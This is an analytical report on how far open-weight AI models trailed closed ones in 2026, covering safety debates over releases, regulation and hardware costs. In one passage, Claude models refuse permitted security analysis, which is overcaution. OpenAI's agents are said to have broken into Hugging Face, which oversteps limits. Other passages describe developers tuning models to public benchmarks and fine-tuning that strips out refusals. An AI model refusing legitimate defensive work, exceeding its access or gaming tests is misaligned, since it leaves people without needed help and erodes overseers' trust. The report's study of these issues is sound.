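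The gap in points is the difference between the strongest model's score and the downloadable model's score on the same date. GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after K2.6 and scored 159.4, which put K2.6 about 8 points behind.

The lag in months can change a lot when a model's score changes a little, because the best closed score rises in jumps. Epoch's margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If the model had scored 149.9, it would have fallen just short of GPT-5, and its lag would have been more than eight months instead of five.

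The gap in points depends on the mix of tests. Suppose an open model and a closed one score 90 and 92 on an easy test, and 30 and 50 on a hard one. If an index weights the two tests equally, the gap is 11 points. If it had three such easy tests for every hard one, the gap would be 6.5 points, although neither model had changed. Users also can't tell from a gap in points how long they will have to wait for an open model as good as today's best.

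### The main estimates

Epoch found that open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the average lag was four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index of benchmark performance. For each day in that later period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and measured the lag back to the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores. It counted the leading model as not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations.

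This test is generous to open models, and its estimate of four months is near the low end of what the same data could support. If Epoch had required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months. Epoch also compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, possibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. Leading closed developers also don't always release their most capable models, so Epoch can't score them.

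The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates that downloadable models trail the strongest ones by four to seven months, but its estimate covers only cyber security tasks.

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures the gap in points on its Intelligence Index. *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models were 6 points behind at the end of April, compared with about 13 a year earlier. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3 within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Open models seemed to have almost caught up, but Artificial Analysis (2026) had changed several of the tests in June, so the April and July figures are not strictly comparable.

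Even in April, the gaps on the hardest tests were much larger than the average gap. The three leading open-weight models scored 4 to 12 per cent on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, while GPT-5.5 scored 27 per cent. On a difficult test of coding and computer work, the open-weight models scored 43 to 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 61 per cent.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro on two versions of one index

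Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of its index with version 5 on 27 October 2026, four days after Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives K3.1 Pro 46 points on the new version and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 58. It also says the gap between open-weight and closed models had widened from 3 points to 12. The 3-point gap is consistent with the reported version 4.3 scores of 55 for K3.1 Pro and 58 for the best closed model.

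| Date | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | DeepSeek V3: 22 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 35 | 13 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro: 54 | GPT-5.5: 60 | 6 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3: 57 | Claude Fable 5: about 60 | 3 |
| October 2026, version 4.3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 | 58 | 3 |
| October 2026, version 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | 12 |

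K3.1 Pro was the same model on both versions of the index, but Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. Tests with private questions or held-out answers now account for 60 per cent of the index. Artificial Analysis added a set of 70 scientific research tasks and FrontierCode 2.0, a private set of coding tasks that a model passes only if the software's maintainer would accept its change. It also revised three other tests and dropped three.

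Secret questions matter because a model can do well on public ones without being equally good at the work they represent. The answers may have been in its training data, or the developer may have tuned the model to raise its scores. Moonshot's own results look much better than the version 5 score. According to Metro Libre, Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro, with access to tools, scored 70 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of expert-level questions, against 67.7 for Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding and computer-use test, it reported 65.7 per cent against 66.4. The two models look about equal on these figures alone, but Moonshot chose which results to publicise.

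Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports FrontierCode 2.0 scores of 25.5 per cent for K3.1 Pro and 25.7 per cent for the closed Gemini 4 Argon. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download, beat both with 28 per cent, although it scored only 32 on the whole index, compared with Argon's 50.

In July, Moonshot AI's K3 also came second among all models on AA-Briefcase, a private test built around office projects that last several weeks. K3 scored 1,543 and Claude Fable 5 scored 1,574 on an Elo scale based largely on comparing pairs of answers. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap means Fable 5 would win about 54 per cent of direct comparisons. FrontierCode and AA-Briefcase together make up 30 per cent of version 5, or half of the portion that comes from private tests.

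The other likely explanation is that the new tests are harder, since open models were already further behind on hard tests in April. Some of the hard material is public. Artificial Analysis lists HLE-Diamond, its refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, as not private, and HLE-Diamond counts for 10 per cent of the index.

Artificial Analysis changed the secrecy, subject matter and difficulty all at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the extra 9 points. To isolate the effect of secrecy, a tester could write two sets of questions in the same way, publish one and keep the other secret. If open models later did worse on the secret set and closed models didn't, the open models' developers had probably trained towards the public questions.

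Either explanation makes the earlier estimates look too optimistic for difficult work. If developers had trained their models towards the tests, open models had caught up less than their scores suggested. If the old tests were too easy, open models had caught up only on easier tasks. Epoch's four-month estimate may be too low for the same reasons, and it covers a period that ended before K3 or K3.1 Pro existed. The 12-point gap also depends on which tests are included, and another reasonable mix would give a different number.

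Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which is better suited to comparisons over time. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. This method can place models evaluated on different tests on one scale, as long as the tests overlap enough. Artificial Analysis plots open-weight and proprietary models on this scale by date, so readers can look for a gap in months as well as points.

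The leading closed score has also kept rising. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 59 the day after version 5 appeared, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* later reported a score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is 19 points above K3.1 Pro.

### What one developer releases and what it keeps

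The industry-wide gap between open and closed models shows how far the models anyone can download trail the best model on sale. It doesn't show whether developers release their own best work. To find that out, we have to compare the models each developer publishes with those it keeps closed.

In August 2025, the gap between OpenAI's own downloadable and closed models was more than twice the gap across the industry. On Epoch's index, the larger gpt-oss model scored 140.8, which was 9.2 points below GPT-5's 150.0 and also below OpenAI's o1 from the previous December. Alibaba had already released a Qwen3 model that scored 145.8, so the best downloadable model from any company trailed GPT-5 by 4.2 points.

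Meta now has a gap of this kind between Muse Spark Open and the closed Muse Wonder, but outsiders can't measure it properly until someone independent runs both models on the same tests. Muse Spark Open is probably far behind the leading closed models, though Meta calls it the most powerful open-weight model an American company has released, according to Mint. In November Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once its weights were released. It scored 31, so Muse Spark Open presumably scored less, which would be under half of Fable 5.2's 65.

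Moonshot's best downloadable model trailed its best model overall for only 12 days, until the company published K3.1 Pro's weights. A closed model is not always stronger than an open one. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored 144.9 on Epoch's index in September 2025, slightly below the open Qwen3 model the company had released two months earlier, though the margins of error overlap.

The gap depends heavily on a few developers' choices. When version 5 came out, nobody outside Moonshot and its partners could download K3.1 Pro. The best models with published weights were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both scored 32, 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro closed, the gap would have stayed at 26 points instead of narrowing to 12.

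*What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, an essay from mid-2026, argues more confidently that no single company's withdrawal could do much damage, because six major developers now publish competitive models. It points out that the field barely noticed when Meta turned to closed models in April. But Meta was no longer the leading open developer by then. The version 5 scores suggest that Moonshot would be much harder to replace, at least for people who need the strongest model they can download.

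### What the delay means for users

The same essay argues that open models four months behind are still good enough for most applications. This is plausible because many jobs don't get harder over time. A hospital that wants help with discharge letters needs a model that writes them reliably. It waits a few months for an open model that can, and after that a stronger closed one adds little for that job. In April, Artificial Analysis also found that the leading open models were comparable in capability to the leading closed ones, at between one-sixth and half the price.

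The argument is weaker for long professional tasks, where version 5 suggests that open models trail by more. But the overall gap can overstate or understate the gap on a particular task, so comparing models on the task at hand is more useful. Gemini 4 Argon has a higher overall score than DeepSeek's free download but does slightly worse on FrontierCode, so a software company that chose by overall score would have paid for slightly worse results on that test.

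A short delay matters more when the first to succeed gains most of the benefit. Zuckerberg made this argument when he called a two-month advantage incredibly valuable.

Cyber security is the clearest example. A flaw in widely used software is most useful to whoever finds it first, whether to fix it or exploit it. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, and that OpenAI limited the model to approved security customers. A security team that relies on downloaded models might wait four to seven months for similar abilities, if the UK institute's estimate holds.

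Attackers who rely on downloaded models also have to wait, which gives approved defenders time to fix flaws before those attackers can find them. Firefox users benefit even if they never have access to the stronger model. A small company that maintains its own software benefits much less if it can't get approval, because nobody with the stronger model is checking its code. Part of the gap in hacking ability is deliberate, since Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from K3.1 Pro's training data.

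A lead in AI research might grow by itself, because a developer can use its best model to help build the next one. Suppose a leading developer is four months ahead, and its closed model lets it work 20 per cent faster than a rival that uses the best open model. After a year, the leader has done research that would take the rival 14.4 months, and its lead has grown to 6.4 months.

There is little sign of this so far. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year after March 2023, but that no model since has led for much more than three months before competitors caught up. The average lag of open models did rise from three months to four, but the timing of a few releases could explain such a small change.

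Because the leads are short and open models lag by four months on average, a closed model has usually lost first place by the time an open one matches it. People who rely on downloads can have a model that was recently the best in the world, but they have rarely had the current best.

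## Safety and legal conditions that can stop a release

A developer that wants to publish its best model may still decide that the model is too dangerous, or a government may forbid the release. Either must act before the model's files are published.

### Why weights are unlike other products

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them or see who has them and how people use them. A company that runs a closed model can check its logs for signs of abuse and correct the model quickly.

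Built-in refusals offer little protection because fine-tuning can remove them for far less than the model cost to build. By August 2025, text models with their safeguards removed were already widespread, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Filtered Data Stops Openly Available AI Models from Performing Dangerous Tasks*.

Irreversibility can change a decision even if the model and the danger stay the same. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 100, in invented units, and there is a 5 per cent chance that criminals could do 3,000 worth of damage with it. If the developer offers it only as a service and can cut the criminals off after a tenth of the damage, the expected value is 100 − 0.05 × 300 = 85. If it publishes the weights, nobody can cut them off, and the expected value is 100 − 0.05 × 3,000 = −50. (This assumes that a paid service brings the same benefits as a release,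 which defenders of open release dispute.)

### The case for withholding some models

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made the best-known case for withholding in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accept that openness has done far more good than harm in software and in most of AI. Their argument concerns a small number of very capable models, and it needs four premises:

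1. Some future models will be able to help people do extreme harm, for example by attacking infrastructure or making biological weapons.
2. Publishing the weights gives malicious people that ability without effective safeguards, and nobody can undo it.
3. Openness may help attackers more than defenders. Programmers who find a flaw in open source software can send out a fix, but someone who wants to misuse a model won't install a safer version, and there is no quick patch against a new pathogen.
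4. Developers can provide many of the benefits in other ways, such as giving outside researchers special access to a closed model.

They conclude that developers should not publish such models, at least at first, and should assess the risks carefully before publishing any highly capable one.

### The marginal-risk reply

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues gave a careful answer to such arguments in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They agree that release is irreversible, and list among the distinctive features of open models that developers cannot withdraw access or monitor use. They object mainly to how people measure the harm.

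A model that can help with an attack may add very little to what the attacker could already do with a search engine, existing hacking tools or a closed model. A release should therefore be judged by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could do without it. In the example above, suppose criminals could already cause 2,700 of the 3,000 in damage with another downloadable model. The release then adds only 300, and its expected value is 85 instead of −50.

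To estimate marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to name a specific threat and describe the risk and defences that exist without open models. Researchers should then show what risk the open model adds, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state their assumptions. These steps also test the claim that openness favours attackers. For instance, a convincing scam email written by a model still has to get past spam filters, and defenders can use the same model to improve the filters.

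Kapoor and colleagues point to benefits that require access to a model's weights, such as adapting the model for local needs and doing research that involves changing it. Special access can provide some of these benefits without a release, but only to people the developer approves.

They applied their method to published studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of the comparisons. For most threats, the evidence was too limited to establish the marginal risk, but they thought open models had clearly worsened the problem of fake intimate images.

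Much of the disagreement is about what to do when evidence is missing. Seger and colleagues see uncertainty as a reason to wait, because a release cannot be undone. Kapoor and colleagues worry that governments will restrict a useful technology because of harms nobody has demonstrated.

### What the hacking results of 2026 change

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for one kind of hacking, the automated search for software flaws, partly because they knew of no cases in which criminals had succeeded at it with open models. But in October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The researchers' statement doesn't show how much harder the attacks would have been without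 the model.

British and American government testers compared models more directly by giving them a simulated network attack that starts with reconnaissance and ends with stealing data. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack, though on average it reached only step 17. GLM-5.2, which the agencies considered the best open-weight model at hacking in June, averaged step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The later steps are harder, so Kimi K3's six-step lead over GLM-5.2 may be a bigger advance than it appears. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a separate test of a self-hosted copy, which did well on bounded tasks and was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack.

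Whether K3 added much risk depends on what it is compared with. It gave downloaders considerably more capability than GLM-5.2 did, but less than paying customers could already get from closed models. Those customers, however, risk being noticed and cut off. For someone planning a crime, the fairer baseline is probably the best model they could already use unobserved, and K3 was more capable than that model.

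Assessing each release by its marginal risk can also understate how much risk builds up when releases come quickly. If each new model adds only 10 per cent to the abilities of the last, a developer can call every release a small step, but after five releases those abilities are 61 per cent higher (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). The UK AI Security Institute warns that the growing abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

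A recent security incident also supports the case for open release. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face staff tried to investigate with Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because their guardrails didn't distinguish between analysing an attack and launching one. The staff switched to a compressed version of GLM-5.2 and made progress, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). This is good evidence that security defenders need capable models without a vendor's restrictions, but weaker evidence for publishing the strongest models, since GLM-5.2 was well behind the frontier and a closed developer could offer approved defenders a less restricted version.

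Zuckerberg argues in Meta's August essay that defenders will have more computing power than criminals and so get more from the same model. That is plausible for a large bank or a government, but a small clinic with old software may have no one to run a model. He accepts that critical systems need strengthening in the near term, and proposes that developers share unfinished models with the government and lend it engineers. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, says governments should instead help pause advanced AI development (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

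There is less evidence about biological weapons than about hacking. Zuckerberg points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, and he calls for humility because there are few precedents. But Seger and colleagues' argument about defence is strongest for biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software update. The 2026 results undermine the 2024 judgement about hacking, but they don't show whether a future model would be too dangerous in biology.

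### What developers agree to check

In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta pointed to the model card for evidence that the model had met its release criteria, but promised the full evaluation report "soon". Outsiders therefore could not read the full report until the weights were already public, when an objection could no longer stop the release.

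The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, apparently the source of those criteria, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control over AI. If a model would "substantially contribute" to a specific route to catastrophe, Meta should release it only after putting safeguards in place and checking that they work. Meta also compares each model with similar ones already available, which resembles the marginal-risk approach. Staff usually begin by testing a version without safeguards. This matters most for open releases, because people who download the model may be able to recover something close to that version.

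Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk can approve a release. The chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also runs the division that builds the models.

Zuckerberg's August plan adds an independent board to this arrangement. NeoFeed quotes him as saying that neither he "or anyone else should be the sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed, and reports that the directors will decide whether new models meet the criteria. The Cato Institute (2026) quotes weaker wording from the essay, in which the board reviews "whether each model release adheres" to the criteria. That review could happen after a release, and the quoted words don't mention a veto. Zuckerberg also controls most of the votes that elect Meta's directors, so they may find it hard to resist him for long.

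Mistral gave outsiders access earlier, and the version of Large 4 that specialists and authorities received was less restricted, so it was closer to what a determined downloader could produce. Testing gives an authority time to warn people, though not the power to stop a release. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai used a similar delay to find flaws in other organisations' systems and alert them before it published GLM-5.3 in August. Fixing such flaws before a release can reduce the harm, even if attackers later remove every safeguard.

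### What Moonshot's test result shows

Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the text and the trial-and-error practice environments used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general coding material. Metro Libre reports that the model scored 81 per cent on Moonshot's own test with these measures and 90.5 per cent without them.

The comparison is sensible because the two versions are similar apart from the measures. If the unverified figures are right, the share of problems the model failed to solve doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent, so it still solved about four out of five.

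The percentages alone don't show how reliable the difference is. A model would get these scores by solving 17 and 19 problems out of 21, or 162 and 181 out of 200. Two more failures out of 21 could easily be chance, but chance would be an unlikely explanation for 19 more out of 200.

Moonshot aimed not to extend the frontier of hacking ability, which closed models set. But The Indian Express reports that K3.1 Pro did better on the test than K3, which people could already download. The release could meet Moonshot's standard and still give hackers a better free model than they had before.

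The score also doesn't measure the effects of training the model further. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing the data balanced cost and effectiveness well but was "not perfect".

### Whether filtering survives further training

A model's refusals are fragile because the model usually still has the underlying knowledge. If developers keep dangerous material out of the training data, the model may never learn it, and anyone who wants the ability would then have to teach it from scratch.

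The best evidence that filtering training data can work comes from a 2025 study by the University of Oxford, the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers used keyword lists and a trained classifier to find text relevant to biological threats, and removed about 8 to 9 per cent of the data. They trained models from scratch with and without the removed material. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones on standard tests of reasoning and science. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through 10,000 training steps and more than 300 million tokens, over ten times better than earlier methods.

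That is a strong result for the threat tested, but the models had only about 7 billion parameters, against 2.8 trillion for K3.1 Pro. A larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from related material, and a well-funded group could train for longer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

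Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology. A model can write good software without knowing much about biological viruses, but finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as writing or repairing one. Moonshot deliberately kept those skills. If Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by continuing K3's training, the model may also have inherited knowledge from K3, because the filter would only have kept out new material.

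Researchers have also tried to make a model's refusals survive further training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined two such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the tests could make the protection fail. A developer's claim that a safeguard is durable is therefore weak evidence until outsiders have tried to break it in several ways.

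OpenAI was more cautious with gpt-oss in 2025. Before release, its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. They reported that it was still less capable in these areas than OpenAI's closed o3 and added little to what existing open models could do. This kind of test estimates how dangerous a model would be once its safeguards failed, which suits an open release because nobody can recall the model afterward.

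### European Union

The relief that the AI Act gives free and open models is narrow. Their developers don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.Even this relief ends, as Kitson notes, when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training computation is

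6 × active parameters × training tokens

Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would cross the threshold if it were trained on about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion, so K3 is very probably above the threshold. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) concludes that the exemption stops applying at exactly the point where models become frontier models.

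The licences of the big 2026 models are a further obstacle. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines deny the AI Act's open-source exemptions to models whose licences restrict use above a certain scale or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The hosting clauses in the licences for Muse Spark Open, Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 would probably be enough to disqualify them.

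The EU's AI rules do not ban open release, but they require developers of systemic-risk models to test and secure those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and demand an assessment before release. It can also order a recall, which would end official downloads in Europe but would not remove the copies people already have.

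### United States

American policy has favoured open weights but become more hostile to Chinese ones. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release open models. The administration had already dropped a Biden-era rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights.

On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' services that use its models. The department fears that sensitive data could reach China. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). The fear is reasonable for DeepSeek's own app, but less so for a copy of its model run on an American company's servers, which need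 not send anything to China.

The order restricts what agencies may use but does not restrict private companies. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that by mid-October the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List, its main export blacklist, over claims of copying American models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that in November officials were considering making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, in the hope of discouraging use without a ban. Two House committee chairmen have also opened an investigation and written to companies including Airbnb and DoorDash.

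Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at certain chokepoints. Large hosting providers are a likely chokepoint, because few people own enough hardware to run a model like K3. Controls on hosts would be less effective for smaller models, which people can run at home.

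### China

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed the most direct legal limit on open release in any of these places. In addition to the ban on exporting malware-generating technology, developers would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain abilities, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Foreigners could still use restricted models through an app or API.

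K3.1 Pro easily meets the size condition and would need about 160 trillion training tokens to meet the computing condition. A developer could therefore avoid both by building a smaller model, though a good enough model might still be covered because of its ranking.

The draft exempts technology already in the public domain, including through open-source publication, but it is unclear how this applies to new models. If publishing the weights counts as entering the public domain, a developer could avoid the licence requirement by releasing the model. But the government also says open-sourced technology may qualify for "automatic authorisation", which suggests that it expects to authorise at least some releases. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports the commerce ministry's assurance that the controls are limited and that most AI technology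 will remain free to export.

One part of the plan took effect immediately, requiring exporters to register before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal says this covers licensing model weights. Registration is not the same as permission, and the firm warns companies not to treat the proposed exemptions as law. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after the registration duty began and before public comments closed on 15 November, so the new rules did not stop that release. The licensing requirement had still not taken effect by 20 November.

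### Telling safety from a commercial excuse

A developer can truthfully say that a model is dangerous and still withhold it mainly to protect revenue. Outsiders can observe the developer's behavior but not its motives.

| What to check | Suggests safety | Suggests commerce |
|---|---|---|
| The test for release | Set before the results were known | Vague, or set afterwards |
| The reason given | A named ability, with test results | General talk of risk |
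| The developer's paid service | Limits or monitors the same ability | Sells it with few checks |
| What leads to a release | Better safeguards, or an equally capable model already in public | A newer model to sell |

A developer that sells access to a model but keeps its weights private can monitor its own service for misuse, so the arrangement isn't suspicious in itself. It becomes suspicious if the developer does little monitoring.

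OpenAI's postponement of gpt-oss in July 2025 looks like a real safety delay, because OpenAI later released the model and published the results of its worst-case tests. TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model* had described the postponement as indefinite, so sceptics could reasonably have doubted that the model would be released. In 2020, OpenAI said it was offering GPT-3 only through an API both to fund research and to be able to respond to misuse.

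Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed is harder to defend as a safety measure on the available evidence. Kitson reports that Wang cited security and performance as the reasons Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology. That policy covers Meta's best models whatever their abilities, and Wang didn't name a threshold that Wonder had failed. The policy is also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's warning in his essay that restricting capabilities leads to centralisation.

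Developers can reply that they understand their newest model least, so it makes sense to monitor it on their own service before releasing its weights, which can't be undone. They may also have to keep some results secret, because a detailed account of a model's abilities could help attackers. Both points are reasonable, but they justify a delay better than a permanent refusal, and a developer can show confidential results to independent testers who publish only their conclusion. The first reply will look much stronger if Meta publishes Wonder's weights after a period of monitoring than if it waits until Wonder has stopped earning money.

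It is not always clear why a company withholds a model's weights. Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without weights in autumn 2026, after the Chinese government had proposed export controls. The company may have feared misuse or wanted to avoid conflict with the new rules. But it had also kept its best Qwen models closed for much of 2025, before the rules existed, so it may have just gone back to selling its best models.

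## What it takes to run a released model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, but very few people own a machine that can run the largest models. Most users have to choose a smaller model or rent access to a large one.

### How much memory a model needs

A machine needs enough fast memory for the whole model and for the work in progress:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

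A parameter takes one byte of memory when stored in 8 bits and half a byte when stored in 4. Storing parameters in fewer bits, called quantization, saves memory but rounds each number more coarsely, which can reduce accuracy somewhat. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) advises companies to test quantized versions separately, because they may differ from the original in behaviour and security.

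Most of the working memory goes to a cache of intermediate results for the text so far, so the software doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the conversation and the number of people using the model at once.

In practice, the formula gives a minimum. Meta's Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, so at 4 bits per parameter it should take 15 GB. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer* gives 18 GB for a compressed version. vLLM's *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes another 4-bit version whose weights take 25.4 GB, presumably because some are kept at higher precision. With the cache, that version used 28.8 GB of the 32.6 GB on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card.

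For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula must include every parameter, even the inactive ones. Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for each token, or 21 GB at 4 bits. Leaving the rest on disk and fetching each token's experts as needed is possible in theory but slow. A fast solid-state drive reads about 7 GB a second, so fetching 21 GB would take three seconds per token, and a 500-token answer would take 25 minutes. Some experts would still be in memory from the previous token, which would save a little time. Memory that reads 1.2 terabytes a second can read the same 21 GB in less than a fiftieth of a second.

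### Three large models and the machines that hold them

The table applies the formula to three models from autumn 2026 and leaves out working memory. The server prices are rough assumptions because dealers quote them individually.

| Model | Size at 8 bits | Hardware | Size at 4 bits | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | 816 GB | Four 256 GB Mac Studios, about $38,000 | 408 GB | Two 256 GB Mac Studios, about $19,000 |
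| Mistral Large 4 | About 1,000 GB | Server with eight Nvidia H200 processors, about $300,000 | About 500 GB | Three 256 GB Mac Studios, about $28,500 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 2,800 GB | Two servers with eight Nvidia B300s each, about $1 million | About 1,400 GB | One such server, about $500,000 |

Meta says that two linked Mac Studios with Apple's M5 Ultra chip can hold Muse Spark Open, because each can have up to 512 GB of memory available to its graphics processor. The formula supports this, since at 8 bits the model leaves about 200 GB of the combined terabyte for the cache and the operating system.

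Apple had not announced a price for the 512 GB machine when Meta made the claim on 15 October. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) puts four of the 256 GB machines at roughly $38,000, or $9,500 each. The previous generation cost $8,099 with 256 GB and $11,699 with 512 GB, according to Geerling's *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*. If the prices of both sizes rose by the same proportion, two 512 GB machines would cost about $27,000. Engadget says the expense is out of reach for a typical hobbyist but could be a good deal for an organisation with large API bills.

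Kimi K3.1 Pro is far harder to run. If Moonshot publishes the weights at about 4 bits, as it did for K3, an 8-bit copy would be pointless because the extra bits can't restore missing detail. Vast.ai, a marketplace for rented processors, says a single server with eight B300s can run K3, which is the same size. QuantTrio compressed K3's experts to 2.5 bits in *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, so that the model fits on eight older H200s. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors, according to Pipeshift's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3*. Eight are enough to load the model and answer some requests, but a service with many simultaneous users needs far more memory and speed. At the price above, 64 would cost about $4 million.

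### How fast two Macs would run

Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Muse Spark Open "runs great" on the new Macs but gave no speed in tokens per second. That speed can be estimated from how a model answers a prompt, which Willison explains in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*. The machine first processes the whole prompt, at a speed limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, at a speed usually limited by how fast it can read the active parameters from memory.

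Digital Trends' *Meta wants you to run its powerful new AI model* gives a memory speed of 1.2 terabytes a second, presumably for each Mac. At 8 bits the active parameters take 42 GB, so memory speed limits one Mac to 1,200 ÷ 42, or about 29 tokens a second. At 4 bits the limit is 57. If each Mac holds half of the model's layers, the two take turns, and the second adds memory but no speed for a single user. Software can instead split every layer between them so that both work at once, which could nearly double the limit if the cable between them is fast enough. Geerling found that a newer way of linking Macs cut the delay from 300 microseconds to under 50, which made clusters faster as well as larger.

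Actual speeds are often well below the limit. MacStories' *Notes on Early Mac Studio AI Benchmarks with Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B* reports 16 to 24 tokens a second, depending on the software, for a Qwen model with 22 billion active parameters. The same calculation for that older Mac gives a limit of about 66 tokens a second, so the measured speeds were between a quarter and just over a third of the limit. At that efficiency, Muse Spark Open would write roughly 7 to 10 tokens a second at 8 bits and twice that at 4 bits. Better software could raise this considerably, since vLLM measured 68.8 tokens a second for Muse Glimmer on the gaming card, very close to that card's limit.

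Ten tokens a second is about 450 words a minute, which is faster than most people read. But at that speed, an agent working alone on a long coding job would take nearly three hours to produce 100,000 tokens of reasoning and code. Long input documents also delay the first word of the response, because the Macs have much less arithmetic power than a server.

### Own hardware, a host or the developer's API

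Someone who can't or doesn't want to buy these machines can pay a hosting provider or the developer itself for access.

| | Own hardware | Hosting provider | Developer's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | High at the start, then power and staff | Per token | Per token |
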